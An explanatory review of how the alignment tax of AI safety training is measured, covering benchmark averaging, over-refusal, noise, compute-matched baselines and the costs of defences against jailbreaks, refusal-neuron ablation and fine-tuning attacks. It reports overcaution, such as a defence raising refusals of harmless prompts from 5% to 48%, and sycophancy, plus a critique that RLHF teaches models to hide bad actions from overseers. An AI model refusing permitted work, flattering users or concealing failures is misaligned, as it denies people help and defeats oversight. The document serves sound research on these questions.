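Ordinary safety training lowered scores by a plain average of 5.1 points, and gradient projection reduced this loss to 1.9. The paper's headline figure is an "average performance gain" that rises from 33.98% to 42.74%. It matches the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks, four of which test safety. Under this calculation, SimpleQA's fall from 3.33 to 0.53 counts as a loss of 84%, while MMLU's fall of 1.36 points counts as less than 2%. About 7.5 points of the 8.8-point improvement in the headline figure come from SimpleQA, where gradient projection preserved 2.5 points on a test that the model almost always fails. The 12 points it preserved on IFEval are better evidence that the method works, but they add less than 2 points to the headline figure. The researchers do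 advise readers to treat the individual scores as the primary evidence.

Averages also depend on what counts as a capability. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) presents ABS-Align, a defence for models whose parameters are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can disable most of its refusals by switching off a small set of neurons. ABS-Align finds those neurons and gradually switches them off during DPO training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. It then restores the neurons. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the defence cut the score of one such attack from 0.71 to 0.23, where zero means no useful harmful answers.

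The baseline is a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, so any capability loss results from making its refusals harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report the change on five benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which noun a sentence refers to, and the other three appeared earlier. The two means are calculated from the published changes.

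| Model | ARC | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag | Mean of these four | TruthfulQA | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.00 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 | −1.38 | +9.14 | +0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.67 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 | +0.32 | +14.26 | +3.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.60 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 | −0.89 | +13.78 | +2.05 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 | −0.34 | +11.75 | +2.08 |

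Gemma's five changes add up to +3.62, a mean of +0.72, so its tax is negative. Without TruthfulQA, the other four add up to −5.52, a mean of −1.38, and the tax is positive. Counting each gain as zero, as in the clipping example above, gives a tax of 1.10. Leaving out TruthfulQA also changes the sign for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen.

Whether to count TruthfulQA as a capability benchmark depends on the developer's aims. Ouyang and colleagues used it to check whether alignment had worked, since truthfulness was one of their aims. On that view, the gain is a benefit of alignment and shouldn't offset capability losses. The same objection applies to the gradient projection results, where HHH is counted as a general capability although it tests for honesty and harmlessness. Someone comparing products might reasonably count a more truthful model as a more capable one. Either choice is defensible, but researchers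 should make it before they see the scores.

### What a lower score can contain

A model can score lower after alignment because it has lost a skill, but also because it refuses harmless questions, answers in a different format, or is less well calibrated. The difference may also be noise. Identifying the cause matters because each has a different remedy.

Brief retraining is the most direct test for forgetting. A researcher fine-tunes both the aligned model and the baseline on a few dozen examples of the task that are not among the test questions. If the gap between their scores closes quickly, the skill was probably still there, because so few examples could not teach French or algebra from nothing. If the gap remains, forgetting is more likely. Putting worked examples in the prompt is a weaker version of the same test that needs no training, and it recovered much of InstructGPT's loss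 on DROP. Gradient projection doesn't show whether ordinary training erases a skill or suppresses it, because it would prevent the loss in either case.

Refusals lower a benchmark score even when the model has lost no skill. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is (1 − r) × a. A model that used to answer every question with 80% accuracy and now refuses one in ten scores 72%, eight points lower, if it is just as accurate on the rest. To distinguish refusals from lost skill, a researcher can compare the two versions only on questions that both answered, and report the refusal rate separately. Scoring each version on all the questions it answered would be misleading, because a version that refused the hardest ones would look better than it is.

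One comparison in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* shows how large the effect might be. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a sequence of safety training using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The model then scored 99.93% at resisting harmful requests on StrongREJECT, but only 0.07% on SimpleQA and 10.27% on GPQA. GPQA gives four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and ignorance alone can't explain a score of 10%. The model must often have failed to give an answer the grader could accept, either by refusing or by replying in the wrong form. Its GPQA score before training was 22.90%, also slightly below chance, so some of the problem may have been there from the start. None of the four safety tests would have exposed excessive refusal, because they all reward refusing.

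Other benchmarks can miss refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retested an earlier defence, Deep Refusal, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Deep Refusal raised refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, from 5% to 48%. Yet the model's WinoGrande score rose from 64.33 to 69.38 and its HellaSwag score from 64.92 to 72.59. Evaluators usually score these two tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the given options, so the model cannot refuse. On those scores Deep Refusal has a negative alignment tax, although users would find the model far less helpful. ABS-Align kept refusals of harmless questions between 1% and 4%, but its training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts, which probably helped.

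A change of format could explain part of Huang and colleagues' largest loss. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought in all 1,000 examples, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues report accuracy on each benchmark but not the length of the reasoning. One could test this explanation by making both models reason for at least a set length before answering and seeing whether the gap shrinks. Short reasoning in the safety data may not be the whole problem, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. DirectRefusal's thoughts are also identical, and the repetition may do more harm than the length.

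For simpler format problems, a grader that accepts a correct answer in any wording is usually enough.

Format can also distort the safety score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open chat models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no tasks replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful text, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A study of the alignment tax that relied on such a classifier could mismeasure both capability and safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked for the problem by measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Incoherent replies tend to have high perplexity, so researchers can exclude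 them before judging safety.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Young cites work by Hu and colleagues (2025) that extends the alignment tax to calibration. Worse calibration reduces scores that use the probabilities, and it can affect tests that let a model decline when it is unsure. It does not by itself reduce accuracy on a multiple-choice test, which depends only on which option the model ranks highest. To isolate the effect of calibration, a researcher can divide the model's raw scores for the options by a constant, chosen on separate questions so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. This leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, and if a probability-based score then recovers, poor calibration caused the loss.

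Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the SafeChain model's fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about nine points here. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model that Huang and colleagues tested, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 1.01 points. The scores are consistent with the 198-question version of GPQA, where 1.01 points is two questions. Chance could easily produce either result. DirectRefusal's loss on MATH500, by contrast, is 214 problems out of 500.

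Researchers can reduce the noise by comparing answers question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the baseline got right and c the number that only the aligned model got right. The net loss is b − c questions, and if the models were equally good, its standard error would be about √(b + c). After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B got 14 fewer GPQA questions right. If b was 24 and c was 10, that loss is 2.4 standard errors and probably real. If b was 44 and c was 30, it is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a loss. The published percentages fit both cases. Even this comparison covers only one training run, so measuring the variation between runs requires repeating the training with different random seeds.

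### Comparisons that keep training costs fixed

Before-and-after comparisons change cost and capability together. It is also possible to vary capability loss while the amount of training stays almost the same.

Lin and colleagues did this with model averaging. They took the parameters of the model before RLHF, θ0, and after it, θ1, and calculated a weighted average:

θ = (1 − w) × θ0 + w × θ1

Changing w from 0 to 1 moves the model from none of the effect of alignment training to all of it. All the models in between come from the same two training runs, so they have nearly the same training overhead but different capability losses. At w = 0 the model has no capability loss and no benefit from alignment training, although the developer has still paid for all of the RLHF.

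Model averaging gave a better balance of reward and benchmark scores than almost every alternative Lin and colleagues tried, including early stopping and LoRA. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when they replayed up to four times as much text as there was RLHF data. They suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to protect such a wide range of skills.

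Lin and colleagues then improved model averaging by dividing the model's layers into three groups and giving each its own averaging weight. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, this raised reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.10% to 9.32%, so it recovered these scores without giving answers people would like less. Because these figures compare the aligned model with its averaged version, they show how many points averaging recovered but not how large the remaining tax was. Lin and colleagues say the method does not eliminate it.

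A developer can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Filters can check prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Testing the same model with its filters on and then off isolates the capability loss they cause. The parameters are identical in both tests, so forgetting can't contribute, and any systematic loss must come from prompts or answers that the filters blocked or changed. The filters don't add to the cost of training the model, but someone has to build them, and they add time to every request.

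A small loss in this kind of test doesn't show that filters are the better choice for every model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out that filters leave the model as vulnerable as before if an attacker gets around them, and that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without filters. The comparison is more informative for a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided the developer reports blocked answers separately from wrong ones.

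## When aligned models score higher

In some of the results reported so far, the aligned model scored higher. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and all four ABS-Align models gained on average when TruthfulQA counted as a capability. Such results suggest that the gains from alignment can make up for its training overhead. Whether they do depends on why the score rose and on what the developer could have gained by using the same compute another way.

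### An alignment prompt that helped large models

An early report of a gain is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to align models with only a prompt. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it before the team had built any of its tests, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The team gave the prompt to seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before.

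The team ran the coding tests on versions of the models trained further on 100 billion tokens of Python. In HumanEval, a model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and must write working code. The team adapted QuixBugs, a set of bug-fixing problems, to the same format. On both tests, the prompt significantly lowered the smaller models' scores and noticeably raised those of the 13B and 52B models. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. But the spacing and punctuation of the passages changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so that loss is weak evidence of a tax.

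The gain in coding is also hard to interpret because the researchers didn't only add the prompt of 14 conversations. They also presented each problem as a request from a person and began the assistant's reply with the claim "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". Language models continue a text in keeping with what came before, and code that follows such a claim is more likely to work. Some of the gain may therefore come from the claim, which has little to do with being helpful, honest or harmless. Running the large models with the claim but without the 14 conversations would separate the two effects.

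### Moving the cost of a prompt into training

A prompt adds almost nothing to training overhead, but it requires extra compute at every use. The prompt for the Anthropic models took up roughly 6,700 tokens of their 8,192-token context, leaving only about 1,500. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 52B model needs about 7 × 10^14 operations to process the prompt. If a question and its answer total 400 tokens, the prompt takes nearly 17 times as much compute as they do. The operator can avoid most of this by storing the processed prompt and reusing it, though it still occupies memory and space in the context.

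Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if they had already read the prompt, a method they named context distillation. If C is the prompt and X is a stretch of other text, the training minimises

D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where p₀(X | C) stands for the original model's predictions with the prompt in view, p(X) for the predictions of the model in training without it, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. In practice, the 52B model read the prompt followed by a sample of text, and the program stored its 50 most probable next tokens at each position. Half the samples were general pretraining text and half were questions from the website Stack Exchange. Models of every size then trained to reproduce the stored probabilities.

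Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would be simpler, but its effect differs from that of putting the prompt in context. Given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list instead trains the model to predict more lists like it, but doesn't train it to begin a new text with 64.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests and had a similarly small drop in performance on Lambada. Contractors who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality.

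Distillation shifted the main computational overhead from each use of the model to its training, while the benchmark score hardly changed. For the 52B model, reading one full-length sample with the prompt takes about 8.5 × 10^14 operations, and training on its 1,500 tokens of text takes about 4.7 × 10^14. Together, that is roughly the compute needed to read the prompt twice. If nobody stores the processed prompt, distilling on a million samples therefore recovers the compute after about two million uses. These are rough estimates from the published model sizes, but they show why a benchmark score is a poor guide to total compute.

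### The "alignment bonus"

Anthropic also reported gains from RLHF in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The team trained models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers talked mostly to 52B models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Most experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then used 137,000 prompts from these conversations and 369,000 written by a language model. OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into this stage to protect InstructGPT's scores, but Anthropic did not.

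Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, science and reading. RLHF lowered the average for small models. With no worked examples in the prompt, it raised the average for the 13B and 52B models, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus". With a few worked examples, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was the only benchmark where the large models did not improve. The researchers answered "an almost-categorical no" to whether alignment training compromises capabilities, at least for large models.

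The bonus probably came from elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Worked examples show a pretrained model what kind of answer is expected, and RLHF can teach the same thing. If RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning skill, the large RLHF models should have kept their lead when both versions were given examples. Elicitation would also help explain why labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

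The coding results agree with this explanation. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had already trained on Python, using feedback that contained hardly any code. To make the comparison fair at 52B, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and kept the best. RLHF improved the model's HumanEval score, but the same code model did slightly better without RLHF when its prompt included a couple of code examples. A developer who wanted only the higher coding score could have written that prompt instead of running RLHF.

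Model size may explain less of the losses in small models than it appears to. The feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so small models had to learn from judgements of text quite unlike their own. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The bonus also does not isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because it was measured against a baseline that had only been pretrained. Isolating that effect would require a helpful-only baseline, and other results in the paper suggest that harmlessness training can make models less helpful. Early in the project, many models learned harmlessness too well and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons also did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. The bonus should therefore be attributed to the combined training, and most of it probably came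 from the helpfulness training.

### The case for a negative tax and the replies to it

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong on 18 September 2024, turned these results into a general argument. It describes systems that are more capable because of the properties that make them safe, which would be better than the zero tax that LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page treats as the best possible case. The post argues that companies will not stop racing to build capable AI, so the safest methods in practice are those that even a company with no interest in safety would adopt. Its main example is RLHF, which it says all the leading laboratories use, and it notes that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its pretrained version. The post also suggests building something like human empathy into AI systems, but it reports no measured gain from doing so and calls the whole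 idea fairly speculative.

One commenter objected that the alignment tax cannot be negative, because a developer could tell raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and the resulting model would probably be at least as capable and would not annoy users by refusing. The post's writers replied that some methods inherently improve both alignment and capability, and that RLHF explains most of the difference between pretrained GPT-4 and the released model. The two sides were using different baselines. In the same system, RLHF as a whole can have a negative tax relative to the pretrained model while its harmlessness component has a positive tax relative to a helpful-only model.

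Another commenter argued that an agent with one goal must become less capable of achieving it if it also has to serve someone else's. The writers answered that designers could make other people's interests part of the agent's own goal. This changes the agent's goal but doesn't remove the loss, because the agent will still give up some of what it originally wanted whenever that conflicts with other people's interests.

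Other replies questioned whether test scores were the right evidence. One commenter noted that alignment research could make current models more useful on average while a safe version of some future, world-changing AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The writers agreed. Another critic argued that RLHF makes matters worse because it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the failures researchers need to see. The writers thought this was false of current models. If the critic is right, though, the harm from RLHF is that problems go unnoticed, which no capability benchmark would measure.

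The post's evidence from reasoning models was also weaker than it looked. It cited OpenAI's o1 as the best evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents neither confirm nor deny that the company trained o1 this way.

The most useful reply for measurement was about cost-effectiveness. The commenter argued that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to raise capability, spending the money on alignment has a positive tax even when the score goes up. The writers agreed that money spent on alignment can't be spent elsewhere, but argued that an alignment method might itself be the cheapest way to improve some capabilities. Researchers can test that claim by training one more model.

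### The compute-matched baseline

The extra model is the compute-matched baseline, which is given the same extra compute as the aligned model, but only for capability training. The following invented numbers illustrate the difference this baseline makes.

| Model | Training compute (units) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 60 |
| Aligned model | 110 | 64 |
| Compute-matched baseline | 110 | 67 |

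The usual before-and-after formula gives a tax of 60 − 64 = −4. Against the compute-matched baseline, the tax is 67 − 64 = +3. If Sc is the score of the compute-matched baseline, the two figures are related by

S0 − S1 = (Sc − S1) − (Sc − S0)

or −4 = 3 − 7. The published tax is the compute-matched tax minus the seven points that ordinary training would have gained. It can be negative simply because the base model had room to improve.

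A compute-matched tax can be negative too. If the extra ten units of ordinary training had raised the score only to 62, the tax would be −2, and alignment training would be the better use of the compute even for a developer who cared only about this test. This is the situation the post refers to. The published figure would still be −4, so readers cannot use it to tell the two cases apart.

Neither negative figure means that the training overhead is zero, though a higher score may justify it. The aligned model in the example took ten more units than the base model, regardless of its score. Anthropic's bonus came after crowdworkers had made 140,000 comparisons and the company had trained reward models and run reinforcement learning.

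The compute-matched baseline depends on how well the researchers use the compute to improve capability, so a poor choice of training data for it will make the alignment tax look too small. Labelling costs can also differ even when compute is matched. A baseline matched on total spending would be fairer to a developer with a fixed budget, but it requires prices that companies rarely publish.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that come close to this design. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The baseline was trained on 550 billion tokens, and an aligned version was trained on the same amount plus 5.5 billion tokens (1% more) of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. Before post-training, the baseline chose a misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios and the aligned version did so in 9%.

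All the models then had identical post-training. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks was 49% for the baseline and 45% for the aligned version. Two versions that took less compute, and saw the documents only near the end of training, scored 47%. Giving the baseline another 1% of ordinary text could hardly have changed these results, so the compute-matched tax is also about two to four points. Tice and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each kind, at about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so they can't rule out chance variation. Those hours also exclude the compute used to generate the documents with other language models.

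### Explaining recent gains

In several experiments reported in 2025 and 2026, models scored higher on capability tests after safety training. The training may have drawn out abilities the models already had, given them practice on useful material, or instilled a safety property that itself made them better at the task. Only the last explanation would support the strong claim in the 2024 post.

Useful training data explains at least one earlier gain, since the 175B InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag only when its training included pretraining text. *SAVeR²* trains reasoning models on harmful prompts together with mathematics, coding and other problems that have checkable answers, and measures the tax against the model before any of this training. Here too, the added data could raise scores, so practice in mathematics could offset a loss from safety training and make the method appear to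 have no tax.

*SAVeR²* also defines a second tax, for each training step, that comes nearer to a matched comparison. It compares reasoning performance after a step that uses only the reasoning data with performance after a step that uses both kinds. For a small step of size η, the difference is approximately

−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where g_s and g_r are the safety and reasoning gradients, and the brackets give a positive number when the two point in broadly the same direction. The per-step tax is then negative, and learning to be safe also improves reasoning, as in Young's theory when the two directions coincide. If the gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. But the reasoning-only step does less work, because it skips the safety examples. A compute-matched step would use that time on more mathematics, so a zero on this measure could still hide a positive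 compute-matched tax.

*SafeMath* (2026) studies mathematical word problems with unsafe content and claims that safety alignment "universally enhances mathematical reasoning". It reports that steering a model towards safe text was enough by itself to raise accuracy. The best results, average gains of 2.96% and 4.63% over two comparison models, came from combining two settings and searching for the best values of both. Raising one of these settings improved the model's mathematics but eventually made it less safe, so that part of the gain can't be a benefit of safety. The grader also took the last number in each reply as the answer, so a model that learned to end its replies with the answer would score higher without reasoning any better.

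Reinforcement learning may improve reasoning regardless of what it rewards. *SafeGRPO* (2025), which applies a safety method to models that read images as well as text, reports better general performance after training and attributes it to the reasoning that reinforcement learning encourages. It also reports that models with supervised safety training lost points partly because they stopped giving answers in the required format, so some of its advantage over those models comes from formatting. Rewarding good reasoning on harmless questions might have produced the same gain over the original model.

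*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) provides a better test because its training data were about safety, not mathematics, so practice on mathematics problems is unlikely to explain a higher score. The researchers trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the STAR-1 safety dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much safer and left its accuracy on AIME24 about the same. Reinforcement learning improved both safety and AIME24 accuracy.

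Jia and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration in the model's reasoning but preserves its tendency to check its own work. If so, safer reasoning might also be more disciplined. But they describe the reasoning gain as slight, and AIME24 is a small enough test that chance could explain it. Their comparison also lacks a model trained on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and for the same length of time, but with a reward that does not measure safety. If the safety-trained model repeatedly outscored that model, the safety property would be the likely cause.

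*ReSI* (2026) reports more mixed results. After its safety training, three of four models matched or improved their scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA, and their changes on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged from −0.90 to +2.30 points. The fourth, Ministral, had larger losses on tests of reasoning and knowledge. All four lost between 1.31 and 2.07 points on IFEval. The best model's results alone would therefore be misleading about the method. Each figure compares single runs.

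Safety training could plausibly improve one result in *ReSI*, the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that understands harm better should refuse fewer of them. The share that Qwen answered rose from 96.0% to 98.8%, and DeepSeek's rose from 96.4% to 98.4%, but the other two models each fell by 2.8 points. The percentages fit a set of 250 requests, which would make these changes of five to seven answers. With changes this small and in opposite directions, the evidence that safety itself improves capability is still thin.

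### Which comparison a buyer needs

The compute-matched baseline is usually less useful to a buyer than to a developer. Suppose a company offers the base model and the aligned model from the example at the same price. The buyer can choose the model that scores 60 or the one that scores 64, but the compute-matched model that would have scored 67 doesn't exist. The developer has already paid for the training, so the published tax of −4 is the right figure for this choice. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the four points came from elicitation, useful data or safety, as long as they carry over to the buyer's own work.

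The buyer should still give each model the prompt it would have in use. If a few worked examples raise the base model's score to 64, the aligned model's advantage disappears, as it did for Anthropic's large models on several tests. But the buyer then has to write the examples and pay for the model to read them every time. If a competitor has used its compute on capability and sells a model that scores 67, the compute-matched comparison also matters, because the buyer can now choose that model.

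## Training costs reported by safety methods

A compute-matched comparison requires a figure for the compute used in alignment training, but many papers on safety training don't give one. The others use different units: dollars, hours, passes through the model, or a percentage of some larger training run. Some methods make a model safer than it was before, while others protect its existing safeguards when someone fine-tunes it for a new purpose. The natural baseline for the second group is ordinary fine-tuning, and the overhead recurs with each new round of fine-tuning.

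### Methods that make a model safer

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, report hours and dollars. Their method, OPCT, starts with two copies of one model. The teacher never changes and reads a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The student reads the same question with a misleading addition, such as "THE ANSWER IS C", and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the program calculates

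log p(token | altered prompt) − log q(token | clean prompt)

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Training lowers this difference on average, so the student learns to answer as if the addition weren't there.

The comparison method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the teacher answers the clean prompts once, before training, and the student learns to give the same answers to the altered prompts. This takes much less computation than OPCT, which needs new answers from the student throughout training. In the experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the student wrote four answers to each of 14,222 prompts, about 57,000 in all. For two of the three models, supervised fine-tuning needed only 4,998 answers, which the program reused for different versions of the same question.

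Each figure below is the published total divided by the number of runs. The safety-awareness task trains a model to mention a hazard the user has overlooked.

| Task | Method | Hours per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.4 | $1.50 |
| Sycophancy | OPCT | 16 | $17 |
| Safety awareness | Supervised fine-tuning (shorter runs) | 0.4 | $2.40 |
| Safety awareness | OPCT, Llama 8B | 12 | $17.34 |
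| Safety awareness | OPCT, gpt-oss 20B | 5.6 | $4.51 |
| Safety awareness | OPCT, Qwen 4B | 30 | $1.73 |

The sycophancy experiment used three models but six supervised runs. If each model needed two runs, supervised fine-tuning cost about $3 per model, and OPCT cost 6 to 11 times as much.

Of the OPCT runs in the table, Qwen's took the longest and cost the least. Han and colleagues calculated the dollar figures from the per-token prices of Tinker, a commercial training service. The hours are elapsed time and may include waiting for the service. The dollar figures therefore measure training overhead, while the hours are closer to a measure of schedule delay.

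OPCT, the more expensive method, produced a safer model with a smaller capability loss than supervised fine-tuning. On average, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.1% after OPCT. On gpt-oss-20b, supervised training against sycophancy lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond, IFEval and MATH-500 by 15 to 35 points, while scores after OPCT stayed within about 7 points of the untrained model's. Supervised training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) reduced the same model's accuracy to single digits on all three tests.

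Other models lost less capability, and gpt-oss-20b may be a special case. Its supervised data for the sycophancy task at first included examples without reasoning, which taught the model to skip reasoning until the team removed them. Some of the remaining loss could come from the data's format. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with RLHF or DPO, so the results don't show how its tradeoffs compare with those of other safety methods.

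Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measure training cost in passes through the model instead of dollars. They start from the finding that many chat models depend heavily on one direction in their internal activations to trigger a refusal, and that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing it. Their program finds this direction, blocks it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the model now uses, blocks both and trains again, for ten rounds. When the model reads a harmful prompt, the program blocks the directions by removing the part of the activations that lies along them, as gradient projection does with gradients. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

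Each update to a model takes at least one forward pass, which makes the predictions, and one backward pass, which works out the correction. The table compares five defences, using averages calculated from the published scores for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. CAT and LAT search for a new internal disturbance at every step and train the model to resist it. The XSTest column gives the share of the test's harmless requests that the model answered.

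| Training | Forward and backward passes per update | Successful attacks | General accuracy | Conversation score (out of 10) | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.4% | 63.4 | 6.6 | 92% |
| Augmented refusal training | 1 and 1 | 11.1% | 55.4 | 4.9 | 59% |
| Deep Refusal | 1 and 1 | 3.3% | 62.8 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Fail-closed | about 2 and 2 | 1.6% | 62.9 | 6.3 | 80% |
| LAT | 11 and 11 | 2.1% | 62.1 | 5.9 | 61% |
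| CAT | 11 and 11 | 4.5% | 62.7 | 5.6 | 46% |

Using more compute per update did not reliably produce a better model. Augmented refusal training and Deep Refusal tied for the least compute per update, but augmented refusal training lost eight points of accuracy, while Deep Refusal lost less than one. CAT and LAT used 5.5 times as much compute as fail-closed training and did no better on any of these averages. Chance could explain the small difference in successful attacks between LAT and fail-closed training. The fail-closed models had also trained on 200 XSTest prompts, which probably helped them in the last column, which covers only 50 test prompts per model.

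Passes per update are a rough measure of compute. Fail-closed training needs two because it handles harmful and harmless examples in separate batches. Two passes over half-sized batches take about as many operations as one pass over a full batch, so the overhead per example could be close to zero. The count also doesn't include how many updates a method needs. Ten rounds with 9,700 examples means training on up to 97,000 examples, however little compute each one takes.

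Developers can shorten this training with a modest loss in quality. When Coalson and Hong used a quarter of the data on Gemma2-2B, the attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 2.2% and general accuracy fell from 60.3 to 60.0.

### Methods that protect a model during later tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that examples with large gradients did the most damage. These were often questions with very short expected answers, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to reply at length.

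Bach and colleagues select examples from each batch before training on them. Their method calculates the model's error on every example and discards those with unusually high or low error, leaving about two thirds of the batch. It then calculates a separate gradient for each remaining example and trains only on those whose gradients are closest in size to the median, which make up a fifth of the batch. They report a computational overhead of 51%, because selecting the examples takes more computation than skipping the others saves.

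They fine-tuned three chat models on four tasks in sequence and averaged the results over the stages:

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary tuning | Harmful answers, random examples | Harmful answers, selected examples | Task score, ordinary tuning | Task score, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5 | 46.4 |
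| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Compared with ordinary tuning, the method has a 51% training overhead and a capability loss that is close to zero for Llama and negative (a gain) for the other two models. On Llama, random selection, which involves no gradient search, accounted for almost half of the reduction in harmful answers, so only the rest should be attributed to the search. The harmful-answer rates varied widely between stages, especially on Llama.

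Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, spend extra effort only when training looks risky. Their program gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1 and minimises

(1 − β) × (error on the new task) + β × (KL distance from the original model)

where β rises with s. Harmless batches can change the model freely, while risky ones can hardly move it. After models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on 300 harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left them giving harmful answers about 97% of the time, compared with 2% to 9% under this method.

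The overhead depends on where the risk score comes from. One option is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, and Goel and colleagues call its runtime overhead negligible. In the other, the original model and the model in training both write answers, and gpt-oss-20b scores them. This option captures more of the meaning but adds text generation and judging to every batch. Neither adds overhead after training. Storing the original model's predictions in advance saves compute but uses more memory.

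### Testing can cost more than training

The fine-tuning runs are so small that safety tests can use most of the GPU time. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project took about 5,200 GPU hours, with 6% (roughly 310 hours) spent on training and 80% (roughly 4,160 hours) on creating jailbreaks.

Han and colleagues spent about 16 hours on OPCT training against jailbreaks. Testing took another 72 hours, including 45 to train a separate attacking model against each target. The tests covered nine models, including the untrained and supervised versions. If a third of the testing time went to the three OPCT models, testing them took 24 hours, which is still longer than the 16 hours of training.

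Much of this work served to compare methods for a paper, and a developer who had already chosen a method could skip it. But some testing is part of making the model. Fail-closed training produces a candidate after each of its ten rounds, and Coalson and Hong chose the final model by attacking all ten. Training overhead should include this testing, but a count of passes per update leaves it out.

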